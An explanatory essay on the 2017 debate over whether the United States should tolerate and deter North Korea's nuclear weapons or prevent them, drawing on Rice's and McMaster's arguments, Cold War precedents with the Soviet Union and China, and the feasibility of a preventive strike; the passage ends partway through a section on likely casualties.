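# Tolerate and deter, or prevent: the debate over a nuclear North Korea

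## What did each side claim in 2017?

The debate over a nuclear North Korea is about whether the United States can tolerate North Korean nuclear weapons or must prevent them. North Korea is a hereditary dictatorship that never signed a peace treaty after the Korean War of 1950–53, in which American troops fought alongside South Korea. It first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Negotiated deals, sanctions and pressure through China, its main trading partner, all failed to stop the programme, and by 2017 American cities were coming within reach of North Korean missiles.

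Supporters of the tolerate-and-deter position think the United States can live with North Korea's nuclear weapons, without approving of them, by threatening to retaliate if North Korea uses them. Supporters of prevention think the United States must use pressure, and force if necessary, to keep North Korea from having nuclear weapons that can hit American territory. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser until January 2017, gave the best-known statement of the tolerate-and-deter position. H. R. McMaster, an army general who held the same post under Donald Trump, became the chief spokesman for prevention.

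The crisis escalated quickly during the debate. North Korea tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a type with a range of more than 5,500 km, on 4 July 2017 and another on 28 July. On 8 August Americans learned that the country might have built a warhead small enough to fit on such a missile. Trump responded the same day by promising "fire and fury" if North Korean threats continued. By the time CNN's *Anderson Cooper 360 Degrees* (2017) went on air that evening, North Korea had threatened Guam, a US territory in the Pacific that hosts American forces. On 3 September it carried out its sixth nuclear test, by far its largest. It said the device was a hydrogen bomb, and most outside estimates of the yield exceeded 100 kilotons, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb. On 29 November it fired its longest-range ICBM yet. Rice therefore wrote before the year's two most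 impressive tests, and McMaster gave his fullest answer days after the second.

### Deterrence, preventive war and pre-emptive attack

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by making it expect to lose more than it gains. A threat of retaliation deters only if the state making the threat can carry it out and the opponent believes that it would. The opponent must also know which acts would bring retaliation, care about what retaliation would destroy, and be able to weigh that loss against what it hopes to win. It must also expect to be safe if it holds back, since a ruler who thinks an attack is coming anyway has little to lose by striking first. McMaster doubted that Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader since 2011, could weigh the losses against the gains. Rice worried more about whether Trump was making clear which acts would bring retaliation and giving Kim reason to believe he would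 be safe if he held back.

Deterring an attack on an ally, in this case South Korea or Japan, is harder than deterring an attack on oneself. Strategists call the promise to retaliate on an ally's behalf extended deterrence. Wolfsthal (2017), in *How to Reason With a Nuclear Rogue*, wrote that a North Korean ICBM would make the allies' leaders worry about whether an American president would trade Seattle to protect Seoul, or risk Los Angeles for Tokyo. This fear is called decoupling, meaning that an ally loses protection because its protector's own cities have become vulnerable.

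A preventive war is an attack meant to stop a threat that may grow later, when the other side is not about to attack. A pre-emptive attack is one on an opponent that the attacker believes is about to strike. Lawyers have long accepted pre-emption, as a form of self-defence, more readily than preventive war. In 2017 people used the words loosely. Time reported that Rice told CNN a "pre-emptive war" would be catastrophic, though she was opposing an American attack when no North Korean one was imminent. In her article she allowed that an imminent attack might make war necessary, so she and McMaster were not disagreeing about pre-emption in the strict sense.

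### Rice's case

Rice published her article in the New York Times on 10 August, two days after the "fire and fury" remark. She wrote that North Korean bluster was familiar and that a fresh burst was predictable that month, because the United Nations had just imposed strong sanctions and the United States and South Korea usually hold joint exercises in August, which make Pyongyang nervous. She was alarmed instead by the American reaction. In Newser's summary, she thought it would be "folly" if Trump was bluffing, because the empty threat would damage American credibility, and "lunacy" if he meant it, because he might start an unnecessary war in Korea. She estimated that such a war would cause hundreds of thousands of casualties, perhaps millions.

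She then called Kim "vicious and impetuous, but not irrational". The rest of the case depends on his not being irrational. A ruler can be cruel and rash and still want to stay alive and in power, and if he does, a threat to both can restrain him. Wolfsthal, who had helped write the memo on North Korea for Trump's incoming team, had reasoned the same way a month earlier. He wrote that, as far as outsiders could tell, North Korea sought the weapons to preserve the regime and was not a suicidal state. On this reading, Kim's wish to survive makes him hard to disarm but also makes him deterrable, because he would not survive using the weapons.

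James Clapper, director of national intelligence under Obama, took a similar view but was less certain. On the day Rice's article appeared, he told CNN (2017) that Kim was "rational on their scale", but also that Americans had little insight into how North Korea makes decisions. That is a problem for Rice, whose policy depends on reading Kim correctly, and equally for anyone who claims he cannot be deterred.

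Having argued that Kim values survival, Rice turned to precedent. "History shows that we can, if we must, tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea," she wrote, as the United States had tolerated the far larger Soviet arsenal. Her programme for doing so had five measures, most of which the Washington Examiner (2017), in *Susan Rice: US can 'tolerate' nuclear weapons in North Korea*, set out the same day:

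1. Rely on deterrence, by making clear that any use of nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies would bring the annihilation of North Korea. The same red line, meaning a declared limit whose crossing is supposed to bring a stated response, would cover the transfer of a nuclear weapon to anyone else.
2. Stop the reckless rhetoric, so as not to blunder into war. Rice wanted John Kelly, the White House chief of staff, to rein in Trump himself as well as his surrogates.
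3. Strengthen defences against missiles.
4. Tighten sanctions further.
5. Open talks with China and look for ways to negotiate the North Korean arsenal down.

As the list shows, "tolerate" implied little approval. Rice wrote that the United States should not "legitimize" North Korea as a nuclear state, and two of her measures, sanctions and negotiation, make sense only if Washington still wants the weapons gone. Adam Mount of the Federation of American Scientists thought disarmament was out of reach, but he later argued in a Texas National Security Review roundtable that dropping the goal could damage American alliances and the worldwide effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The North Korean government wanted more than toleration. Choe Son Hui, a senior North Korean diplomat, said in October that Washington would have to "get along" with her country's nuclear status, according to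 the Arms Control Association's *Trump Boxes U.S. In on North Korea*.

The threat of annihilation is believable as a response to a nuclear attack on an American city, but much less believable as a response to a shipment of nuclear material that inspectors trace to North Korea months later, because an opponent may discount a threat that seems out of proportion to the offence. Wolfsthal was more careful. He wanted the United States to treat any attempt to sell nuclear weapons, enriched uranium or plutonium as an act of aggression that called for a direct response, but he left the size of that response open. He also wanted limits on missile exports and a plain statement that having nuclear weapons did not entitle North Korea to launch conventional or cyber attacks. To prevent misunderstanding, he proposed immediate talks in which American officials would tell North Korea exactly which acts would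 bring a military response.

Rice also said on CNN that day that, rhetoric aside, Trump was threatening to answer an attack on the United States with full force, which was ordinary deterrence and "the appropriate approach". But she said nobody knew where the red line lay. Trump had tied "fire and fury" to further North Korean threats, and North Korea threatened Guam within hours. Wolfsthal had already made a similar complaint about Trump's January tweet that a North Korean ICBM "won't happen", since North Korea tested one in July. Such episodes make later warnings harder to believe, including those on which Rice's own policy relied.

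Rice also conceded that two decades of American policy, including her own years in office, had failed to stop the programme. John Bolton, a former ambassador to the United Nations who would replace McMaster in 2018, made the same admission at the start of *China is America's last diplomatic hope for North Korea*, an article in The Hill. He traced the failure to the Agreed Framework of 1994, in which the Clinton administration had promised North Korea fuel oil and two reactors. Rice concluded from the same record that, after four administrations of both parties had tried everything from sanctions to covert methods without success, there was little reason for confidence in a fifth attempt, and Washington needed a policy for the weapons that existed.

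### McMaster's replies

McMaster had taken the opposite position before Rice wrote. In an interview that MSNBC aired on 5 August, he raised the phrase "preventive war" himself and said that North Korean nuclear weapons able to threaten the United States would be "intolerable from the president's perspective". The Korea Times' *US preparing for 'preventive war' with N. Korea* (2017) quoted him as saying that such a war was among the options the government was preparing. Lucey (2017), in *Trump national security adviser stresses North Korea threat*, reported from the same interview that he expected "a very costly war".

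On 13 August, George Stephanopoulos of ABC's *This Week* put Rice's view to McMaster and asked whether she was right. "No, she's not right," McMaster answered, and he asked how "classical deterrence theory" could apply to a regime like North Korea's. He said the regime treated its own people with unspeakable brutality, posed a continuous threat to its neighbours and perhaps now a direct threat to the United States, and imprisoned or killed anyone who seemed to oppose it.

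This was the weakest form of his case, and critics attacked it immediately. Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, replied that the United States had deterred brutal regimes with nuclear weapons before. The American Conservative's *North Korea and McMaster's Deterrence Dishonesty* accused McMaster of either misunderstanding deterrence or misleading the public. The National Interest's *Understanding the Case for a Strike on North Korea* later laid out the reasoning in steps: the regime is brutal, so it is irrational, so nobody can deter it, so a strike is justified. The inference from brutality to irrationality is weak, because a dictator who kills his rivals may be making a rational choice to stay in power. If a brutal leader can also have a strong wish to survive, McMaster's list on ABC shows that Kim is dangerous but not whether threats work on him.

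McMaster had not softened his position by 19 October, when he told an audience at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, that Trump would not accept a North Korean nuclear threat to the United States. He said that some people asked why not accept and deter, and replied that "accept and deter is unacceptable". Pollack (2017), in *From LeMay to McMaster*, read the August and October remarks together as ruling out deterrence as a way of keeping Kim in check.

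The fullest exchange came on Fox News (2017) on 3 December. The host, Chris Wallace, reminded McMaster that the United States had lived with thousands of Soviet warheads for half a century under mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit. He asked why the United States could not coexist with North Korea on the same unpleasant terms. McMaster replied with several arguments of quite different kinds.

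McMaster said nobody would be willing to bet an American city on Kim's rational decision-making. This argument holds without proof that Kim is irrational, as long as there is enough doubt given the size of the possible loss. McMaster also said Kim intended to use the weapons for "nuclear blackmail", to extract payoffs as the regime had done before, to drive the United States and its allies away from the peninsula, and finally to reunify Korea under his own rule. He worried too that Kim would sell the weapons, saying the regime had sold every weapons system it had ever developed. Even if Kim sold nothing, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan or Vietnam might decide that they needed nuclear weapons of their own.

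Defense One's January 2018 profile, *The World According to H.R. McMaster*, gave a concrete example of the blackmail scenario, in which Kim threatens to burn Los Angeles unless the United States withdraws its support for South Korea, leaving the South open to invasion. James Jeffrey, writing for the Washington Institute, defended McMaster by pointing to this view of Kim's motives.

The blackmail argument is stronger than the argument from brutality, but the two are hard to reconcile. The Center for a New American Security's *The Cataclysm That Would Follow a 'Bloody Nose' Strike in North Korea* (2018) separated them. It defined an irrational leader as one who cannot make the cost-benefit calculations that his own survival depends on, so no outside power can influence them. A blackmailer has to make such calculations constantly, judging what his victim will concede and when to stop pushing.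 If Kim is a blackmailer, threats can influence him, and the outcome depends on whether he believes that the Americans will stand by South Korea when Los Angeles is at risk. McMaster could still have been right about the danger, but it would then come from a contest of nerve in which both sides could still be deterred.

Doubt about Kim's judgement is also an argument against military action. In the winter of 2017–18 the press reported talk of a "bloody nose" strike, a limited attack meant to frighten Kim without starting a full war. Such a strike would stay limited only if Kim, while under American missile attack, decided that retaliating would be worse for him than holding back. Anyone who ordered it because they doubted Kim's rationality would be relying on that same rationality to keep Seoul safe.

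### From pressure to war

Advocates of prevention also considered options short of war. In the same October appearance McMaster said that the United States was in a "race to resolve this short of military action". On Fox he talked as much about persuading China to do more as about what Trump might do alone. Bolton's article, as its title shows, still held out a last hope for diplomacy. Garamone (2017), reporting for the Pentagon, wrote that Jim Mattis, the defence secretary, repeated on a trip to Asia that October that the United States would not accept a nuclear-armed North Korea.

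The administration's policy was hard to reconcile with its timetable. Mike Pompeo, then director of the CIA, spoke at the same think-tank event as McMaster, and both men stressed that North Korea was close to a capability that might lead the United States to fight. Yet both described their policy as economic and diplomatic pressure, which, as Friedman (2017) pointed out, usually takes years to work if it works at all. If the deadline is months away and pressure needs years, the government must either go to war or let the deadline pass, which amounts to toleration. By early December, after North Korea had tested a longer-range ICBM, McMaster was saying that the risk of war was "increasing every day", as The Week reported.

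The people on Rice's side differed in their politics and their reasons. A hostile column in Jewish World Review listed the military historian Max Boot with her among those who thought the situation tolerable. Sokolsky and Miller (2017), in *Donald Trump, North Korea and Inconvenient Truths*, argued that North Korea would not disarm unless its relations with Washington and Seoul were transformed, and might not even then. Kelly Magsamen, a former Pentagon official, told the Senate in January 2018 that preventive force was "nearly impossible" to recommend, even as the least bad option, after a careful look at the costs and alternatives. Magsamen (2018) still wanted a strong military to make deterrence credible, defend allies and support diplomacy.

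Both camps wanted sanctions, Chinese help, and armed forces that Kim would take seriously. They disagreed about what the United States should do if these measures failed and North Korea's missiles kept improving.

### The claims that events can test

Behind the television exchanges lie four factual claims on the prevention side, and the years since 2017 bear on each of them.

**Kim cannot be deterred.** Taken strictly, this means no threat of retaliation will hold him back, and years without a North Korean nuclear attack would count heavily against it. A looser version is that threats usually restrain him, but he is rash enough to blunder into a war. Years without an attack are weaker evidence against this version, because a war that is unlikely in any given year may not happen for a long time, and his conduct in crises is a better test.

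**Kim will coerce other countries.** Evidence for this claim would be payments, South Korean concessions, an American withdrawal, or attacks that Kim would not have dared to make without nuclear weapons. Rice's five measures did little to address coercion. She threatened annihilation if Kim used or transferred nuclear weapons, but he could blackmail other countries by threatening to use them without doing so.

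In warning about proliferation, McMaster treated two predictions as one. The first was that North Korea would sell nuclear weapons or the means to make them. The second was that its neighbours would build their own, which could happen even if North Korea sold nothing.

**Pressure or force could stop the programme with less harm than living with it would bring.** The case for prevention needs this claim even if the others are true, because war could still be the worse choice if Kim were a blackmailer and an arms dealer. Rice's position has a different weakness. If deterrence were likely to fail eventually, even a terrible war in 2017 might have done less harm than a later one against a larger arsenal. Since nobody fought that war, the evidence has to come from what planners knew about the targets they would have had to hit and the guns and missiles North Korea could have fired at Seoul.

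## How far does the comparison with the Soviet Union and China hold?

Rice took her precedent from the Soviet Union. China is in some ways a closer parallel, because American officials in the early 1960s worried that Mao Zedong was unhinged. Sagan (2017), a Stanford political scientist known for his work on nuclear accidents, drew both comparisons in *The Korean Missile Crisis*, an article in Foreign Affairs. He concluded that Americans could learn to live with a nuclear North Korea as they had with a nuclear Russia and China. Whether he is right depends on why deterrence held in the earlier cases and how far the same conditions exist in Korea.

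### How Cold War deterrence worked

The American strategist Bernard Brodie set out the basic idea in early 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. According to Pollack, Brodie reasoned that no defence could stop every attacker, so a country's safety depended on making sure it could hit back. Strategists now call this a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons even after suffering a nuclear attack.

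The number of weapons that survive an attack matters more than the number a country starts with. If a surprise attack destroys each of a country's n weapons with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is pⁿ. With 60 weapons and a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, that chance is less than 5 per cent, and on average three weapons survive. In a real attack the results are not independent, because one overlooked tunnel may shelter a dozen missiles, or one hit on a headquarters may prevent any from being launched. Even so, a leader who orders such an attack must expect to lose cities, or his whole country if hundreds of weapons survive.

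In the late 1950s, Thomas Schelling and others filled a gap in Brodie's idea by explaining how a country may strike first out of fear, even if it does not want war. Suppose it expects damage A if it strikes first and damage B if it waits and the enemy strikes. Striking first looks better if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is greater than A/B. When both sides have secure forces, A is nearly as large as B, and only near-certainty of attack would justify going first. If striking first would cut the damage to a tenth, any chance of attack above one in ten is enough. Each side also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which is why Schelling wrote of "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Strategists call a standoff stable when neither side has much reason for that fear.

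The superpowers took some fifteen years to build nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and through the 1950s American analysts such as Albert Wohlstetter worried that a surprise attack could destroy the US bomber force on the ground. American missile submarines, which are very hard to find, began patrols only in 1960, and the Soviet Union had a reasonably secure force by about the mid-1960s. In the meantime, there were crises over Korea, the Taiwan Strait, Berlin and Cuba. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Sagan writes, both countries' war plans still leaned heavily towards pre-emption. So when Chris Wallace reminded McMaster of half a century of mutual assured destruction, he was including some fifteen years that were much less stable than the rest.

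Many American officers never accepted the theory of deterrence. Pollack's first example is Curtis LeMay, who ran the nuclear bomber force from 1948 to 1957. LeMay talked about deterrence, but when experts warned him that his bombers were vulnerable, he allegedly answered that he would strike first if he saw the Soviets preparing to attack. In 1960 he lobbied against the missile submarines. Later planners kept buying fast, accurate missiles that could destroy Soviet weapons, because they wanted to limit the damage if deterrence failed. Such missiles also give an opponent more reason to fear a first strike. Pollack sees McMaster's 2017 remarks as part of this tradition.

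His history also complicates Rice's precedent. The United States tolerated the Soviet arsenal while trying for decades to escape its own vulnerability to it. That effort was never likely to give a president confidence in a disarming strike against thousands of Soviet warheads. It looks more promising against a few dozen North Korean ones, so Kim has more to fear from it than Soviet leaders did.

### The Soviet Union around 1950

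Preventive war had serious advocates in Washington before and just after the first Soviet test, though President Harry Truman later wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, found advocates among both senior officers and civilians. General Orvil Anderson, who headed the Air War College, taught that destroying an enemy's bombers before they took off was a form of defence. A board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini urged the country to redefine aggression so that American forces could strike first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put the passage in brackets when they sent it to the White House, so that Truman would notice how large a change it was. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for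 peace". When Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview soon afterwards, the air force removed him from his post.

Officials gave fuller reasons in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the policy review of April 1950 that shaped American strategy for much of the Cold War. They doubted that an attack would work. Atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Kremlin give in, and the Soviet army could then overrun most of Europe and Asia. A 1949 military study had estimated that bombing seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry and might stiffen the population's will to fight. The officials also argued that a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" at home, repel allies, and make it hard to build a decent order afterwards. Like Rice, they made an exception for pre-emption.

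The same officials chose to tolerate the Soviet arsenal even though they believed that Stalin sought to dominate the world. Their example therefore weighs against inferring that a dangerous regime must be disarmed by force. It also shows that toleration can be expensive. They wanted a rapid military build-up, paid for partly by higher taxes, and warned that without it the growing Soviet arsenal could bring disaster by 1954. The Soviet Union did not attack that year, but the United States had rearmed by then, so nobody can say whether the warning was wrong or the build-up prevented an attack.

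Western Europe's position in 1950 resembled Seoul's in 2017. The Soviet Union and North Korea could each have responded to an attack on its nuclear programme by devastating an American ally with conventional forces.

### China in 1963–64

President John F. Kennedy was more alarmed by the prospect of a Chinese bomb. One of his advisers said he thought the first Chinese test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified files to reconstruct what his administration considered doing about it. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy feared a nuclear China would be "intolerable", the word McMaster used for North Korea 54 years later. That April the Joint Chiefs listed ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests, from propaganda to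 a tactical nuclear weapon. LeMay signed the covering memo, which described overt force as unrealistic. China might break any promise the Americans extracted, and acting without Moscow risked retaliation and a wider war.

Kennedy therefore turned to Moscow, which had fallen out with Beijing. Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, over lunch in May 1963 but made no progress. In July Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He predicted that the bomb would make China "more restrained", because those who lacked nuclear weapons shouted the loudest.

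The American press was less patient. The columnist Stewart Alsop wrote that autumn about the "madness of Mao Tse-tung" and thought that a "few rather small bangs" would solve the problem. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, came to Washington with a plan for commando raids. Kennedy asked whether the Chinese would shoot down the planes carrying 300 to 500 men to a site as remote as Baotou.

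Until then, nobody in government had worked out in detail what a Chinese bomb would change. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, did so in 1963 and reached a much calmer view. He thought China wanted the bomb to deter attacks on its own territory and was "exceedingly unlikely" to use it first unless the mainland was under serious attack. American forces could devastate China, which could not do the same in return. According to the study, as quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), even Chinese ICBMs would not remove this "basic asymmetry". Johnson expected political trouble, with China's neighbours drifting away from Washington, and he recommended reassuring them and keeping enough conventional force nearby to meet small attacks.

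In a second study, in April 1964, Johnson examined four ways of attacking the programme, including American air raids and sabotage teams from Taiwan. He judged that a successful attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground, and that the Americans might not know where all the targets were. George Rathjens, an official at the US arms control agency, later objected that Johnson had been too relaxed, because losing two or three of its top cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China. McMaster made much the same argument against betting an American city on Kim.

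On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China test a nuclear weapon rather than launch an unprovoked attack alone. The United States kept the option of striking China's nuclear facilities if war broke out for other reasons. Bundy again sounded out Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, about joint action, without success. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

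The test showed how little Washington had known about China's bomb program. American analysts had assumed the bomb would use plutonium and had wrongly identified a plant at Baotou as the reactor producing it. The bomb used enriched uranium, which a plant at Lanzhou had been producing since January, although the analysts thought that plant was behind schedule. Sabotaging Baotou would have left the Lanzhou plant running.

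Mao did not behave as Kennedy and Alsop had feared. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and Burr and Richelson found no sign that the bomb led it to attack its neighbours. When Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969, Moscow threatened China's nuclear sites. President Richard Nixon saw the Chinese bomb as a reason for a new approach to Beijing. But officials had also feared that a Chinese test would push India towards the bomb, and India did test a nuclear device in 1974.

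Mao is the best single case for Rice's side, because he was a brutal dictator who spoke lightly of nuclear war and then acted with care. But he died in 1976, and China did not deploy a missile able to reach the continental United States until about 1981. His record is therefore useful evidence on whether such a ruler would start a nuclear war, but much weaker evidence on whether he would try to blackmail Washington.

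### What is different about Korea

The most obvious difference is the size of the arsenals. Sagan put the top American intelligence estimate of North Korea's arsenal in 2017 at 60 warheads, while the Soviet Union had tens of thousands at its peak. A smaller arsenal means fewer dead if deterrence fails, which favours toleration, but it also makes a disarming strike easier to imagine, which makes a crisis more dangerous. The North Korean force's vulnerability matters as much as its size. Sagan pointed to the ICBM test of late July 2017, which surprised the United States and showed that North Korea could store such a missile, bring it out and fire it before the Americans could react. China relied on a small force of this kind for decades, so size alone does not invalidate the comparison.

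The pressure to fire first weakens the comparison more. Kim cannot disarm the United States, so it could still retaliate if he struck first, and outside a crisis he has good reason to wait. But if he came to believe an attack was under way, he could lose his weapons and his life by waiting, while early nuclear strikes on ports and air bases might stall an invasion. d'Ambruoso (2021), in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, lists this incentive to use nuclear weapons first among the reasons people gave for thinking Cold War theory did not fit the 2017 crisis.

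The United States and South Korea also have a reason to strike first, because destroying North Korean missiles on the ground could save whole cities. Sagan therefore described a three-way fear of surprise attack. In 2013 South Korea's top general said that his forces would strike first to eliminate a North Korean nuclear threat, even at the risk of war, and need not consult Washington. North Korea claimed a right to pre-empt in 2016, and its 2022 law provides for automatic nuclear retaliation if an enemy attack endangers its command system. This supports McMaster's pessimism about the standoff but not his remedy, since talk of preventive war increases the fear that might lead Kim to launch.

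Kim rules alone, as Stalin and Mao did, whereas later Soviet leaders could be removed by their colleagues, as Khrushchev was in October 1964. Sagan worried that Kim's ministers are too frightened to tell him he is wrong, and thought Trump's were not much better placed to do so. His most telling comparison is with Fidel Castro, who in 1962 urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded Cuba. Khrushchev, who controlled the weapons, called this insane, but Kim controls his own. A sceptic in The Strategist's *Tragic but distinguishable postwar states* (2017) asked whether the case for deterrence rests simply on the value Kim puts on his own life and regime. It largely does, and that is a fairly solid basis in ordinary times. It weakens if Kim thinks he is finished, and he may have told his generals to launch everything if an attack kills him, as Saddam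 Hussein did before the 1991 Gulf War.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept embassies in each other's capitals throughout the Cold War and set up a hotline after the Cuban crisis. The United States and North Korea have no embassies in each other's capitals, and in 2017 even the line between the two Koreas was not working. Sagan suggested offering changes to allied military exercises if North Korea restored the line, limited its missile tests and gave advance notice of them. The line has since opened and closed more than once, and North Korea stopped answering it in April 2023. Communication is therefore worse than in the Soviet case, though the contrast with China is smaller because Washington did not formally recognise it until 1979. Of the differences between the cases, this would be the easiest to fix if North Korea were willing.

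Korea is divided between two governments that have each claimed the whole country. Kim therefore has reason to want the South, and also to fear it, because a richer Korean state is ready to replace his. Germany was divided too, and Nye (2017) argued in *Understanding the North Korea Threat* that if the United States could keep a much stronger Soviet Union out of isolated West Berlin for three decades, it could deter North Korea. Kim also cannot attack Japan or South Korea without killing Americans, because nearly 50,000 American troops are stationed in Japan and some 28,000 in South Korea. This partly answers the fear of decoupling.

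Berlin is a less reassuring example than Nye suggested, since it produced some of the worst crises of the Cold War. Sagan hoped to wait until the Kim regime collapsed, as the Soviet Union had. But many Soviet officials went on to run the states that followed, whereas North Korea, as half of a divided nation, would probably be absorbed by the South, with prison or worse for the ruling family. Kim would therefore have less reason to give up power peacefully. Around the turn of 2024 he dropped peaceful reunification as a goal, declared the South a hostile state, and said he would occupy it if war came.

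In Cold War Europe, NATO feared that it would lose a conventional war and threatened to use nuclear weapons first. In Korea, American conventional superiority gives the North that motive instead. Sagan thought that in a long war modern non-nuclear weapons would let American forces destroy almost anything of military value in the North. Washington can therefore threaten to end the regime without threatening nuclear war, which makes the threat easier to believe. It also frightens Kim more, because Saddam and Libya's Muammar Qaddafi gave up their nuclear programmes and later lost power to American-led attacks or the rebels those attacks helped.

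Pollack adds that the American armed forces have modelled their doctrine on their one-sided victory in the 1991 Gulf War, which began with months of massing troops, and that North Korea does not intend to let its enemies fight a war like that. The Quincy Institute has proposed that the allies threaten punishment only for an invasion or a nuclear attack, and respond to smaller provocations by blocking them. Kim would then have less cause to mistake a limited response for the start of an invasion.

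### Was the Cold War survived by luck?

The precedent is weaker if the superpowers avoided nuclear war only by luck. In 1962 the CIA and the armed forces recommended air strikes and an invasion of Cuba, assuming that no nuclear weapons had reached the island, when well over 60 had. During the same crisis an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the Soviets could easily have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber. An American radar crew panicked briefly because somebody had loaded a training tape that simulated a missile launch.

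The Cold War passed without nuclear war, but this is only weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 2 per cent every year from 1949 to 1991, the world would still have had roughly a 43 per cent chance of avoiding it. The same yearly risk in Korea would mean about a 45 per cent chance of nuclear war over thirty years, which few people would call tolerable.

Optimists think the true figure is far lower. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* notes that almost 70 years passed without nuclear use, despite the Soviet collapse and the rise of terrorist groups that wanted the bomb, and treats much of the alarm as exaggerated. That record is consistent with a very small risk, but also with a moderate one and good luck. Sagan, who takes the accidents seriously, told a Stanford audience that he accepted deterrence "reluctantly", according to CISAC's *Why nuclear deterrence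 can work on North Korea*.

His reluctance suggests the better reply, which is to accept that luck played a part and consider what the alternative would have required. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2017) argued that the right question was how the risks of deterring North Korea compare with those of a preventive war, not whether it can be deterred, and judged deterrence less dangerous. The yearly risk also need not stay at 2 per cent. The superpowers lowered theirs with submarines, hotlines and treaties, and the close calls of 1962 came in a week when each side had good reason to expect an attack. Prevention also depends on luck. Sagan thinks an American attack on Cuba would almost certainly have brought nuclear strikes on the invading troops and on the United States, and the men who recommended it did not know the warheads were there.

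## Could the programme have been stopped in 2017, and at what cost?

American forces attacking in 2017 would have had to find North Korea's warheads and the plants that made them, destroy its missiles before launch, and silence the artillery that could reach Seoul. Merely damaging the programme would not have satisfied McMaster. They would also have had to act quickly, because Kim could have used any weapon that survived the first hours.

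### Finding and destroying the weapons

Nobody outside North Korea knew how many warheads it had. Independent experts estimated 20 to 25, the figure used in 38 North's *A Hypothetical Nuclear Attack on Seoul and Tokyo* (2017), while the highest American intelligence estimate was 60. Satellites can easily spot a reactor, but not a finished warhead, which fits in a lorry and can be hidden in any tunnel. *The North Korean Nuclear Challenge* (McInnis, Feickert and colleagues, 2017), a Congressional Research Service report, described an extensive network of underground facilities and increasingly mobile missile launchers. Bandow (2018), in *Avoiding a Korean Calamity*, thought that the United States probably did not know where all the nuclear sites were, and that many of the known ones might be too deep to reach.

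Finding the mobile missiles would have been harder still. Mountains block the view of aircraft watching from a distance, satellites pass over only at intervals, and the slow drones that tracked insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan would not have lasted long against North Korean air defences. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled badly to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Sensors had improved greatly since then, and some strategists argued that mobile forces everywhere were becoming easier to find. Others doubted that the improvement was large enough to matter.

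Better bombs would not have helped the Americans destroy warheads they had not found. If North Korea had 25 warheads and the Americans had located 20 of them, a flawless strike would still have left Kim with five. Christopher Bolan, writing in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, quoted Merrill McPeak, a former head of the US Air Force, as saying that finding and destroying the whole arsenal would take a "house-to-house search".

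The Pentagon said much the same when two Democratic congressmen asked about its planning. In a letter quoted in the Japan Times' *Pentagon says securing North Korean nukes require U.S. ground invasion* (2017), Rear Admiral Michael Dumont, vice director of the Joint Staff, replied that only a ground invasion could locate and destroy every part of the programme "with complete certainty". A president might have accepted less than complete certainty, but he could not have accepted much less, because cities were at stake.

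An invasion would also have deprived the Americans of surprise. South Korean officials expected up to 690,000 American troops, 160 ships and 2,000 aircraft to reinforce them in a war, according to McInnis and colleagues. Forces on that scale take weeks or months to arrive, so Kim would see the attack coming if they massed first. Bombing before they arrived would give him weeks to use whatever weapons the bombers had missed, while the reinforcements landed at ports and airfields within range of his missiles.

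China might also have intervened, as it had in the Korean War in 1950 when American troops advanced towards its border. In August 2017 the Global Times, a tabloid with ties to the Chinese Communist Party, argued that China should stay neutral if North Korea attacked the United States first, but should stop the Americans and South Koreans from overthrowing the regime. This may have been a message from China's leaders or only the newspaper's opinion. Bandow reported that most analysts doubted China would fight for North Korea, though it might send troops to hold a buffer zone in the north.

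McMaster cared most about the missiles that could reach the United States, so the Americans might have destroyed only the ICBM facilities and launch pads, one of the options that McInnis and colleagues listed. North Korea could not have relied on a missile that it had no chance to test. But it would have kept the warheads and shorter-range missiles that threatened Seoul and Tokyo. As with the "bloody nose" strike, the fighting would have stayed limited only if Kim held back. According to Brookings' *Ex-CIA analysts explain why a bloody nose policy on North Korea would backfire*, he would probably hit back to preserve his standing, perhaps at American bases in South Korea, even if Washington made clear that it did not want to topple him.

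### How many people would have died?

Rice spoke of hundreds of thousands of casualties, perhaps millions. Casualties include the wounded, so her range cannot be compared directly with estimates of deaths. It also covers very different wars, from one fought with shells and rockets to one in which nuclear weapons hit cities.

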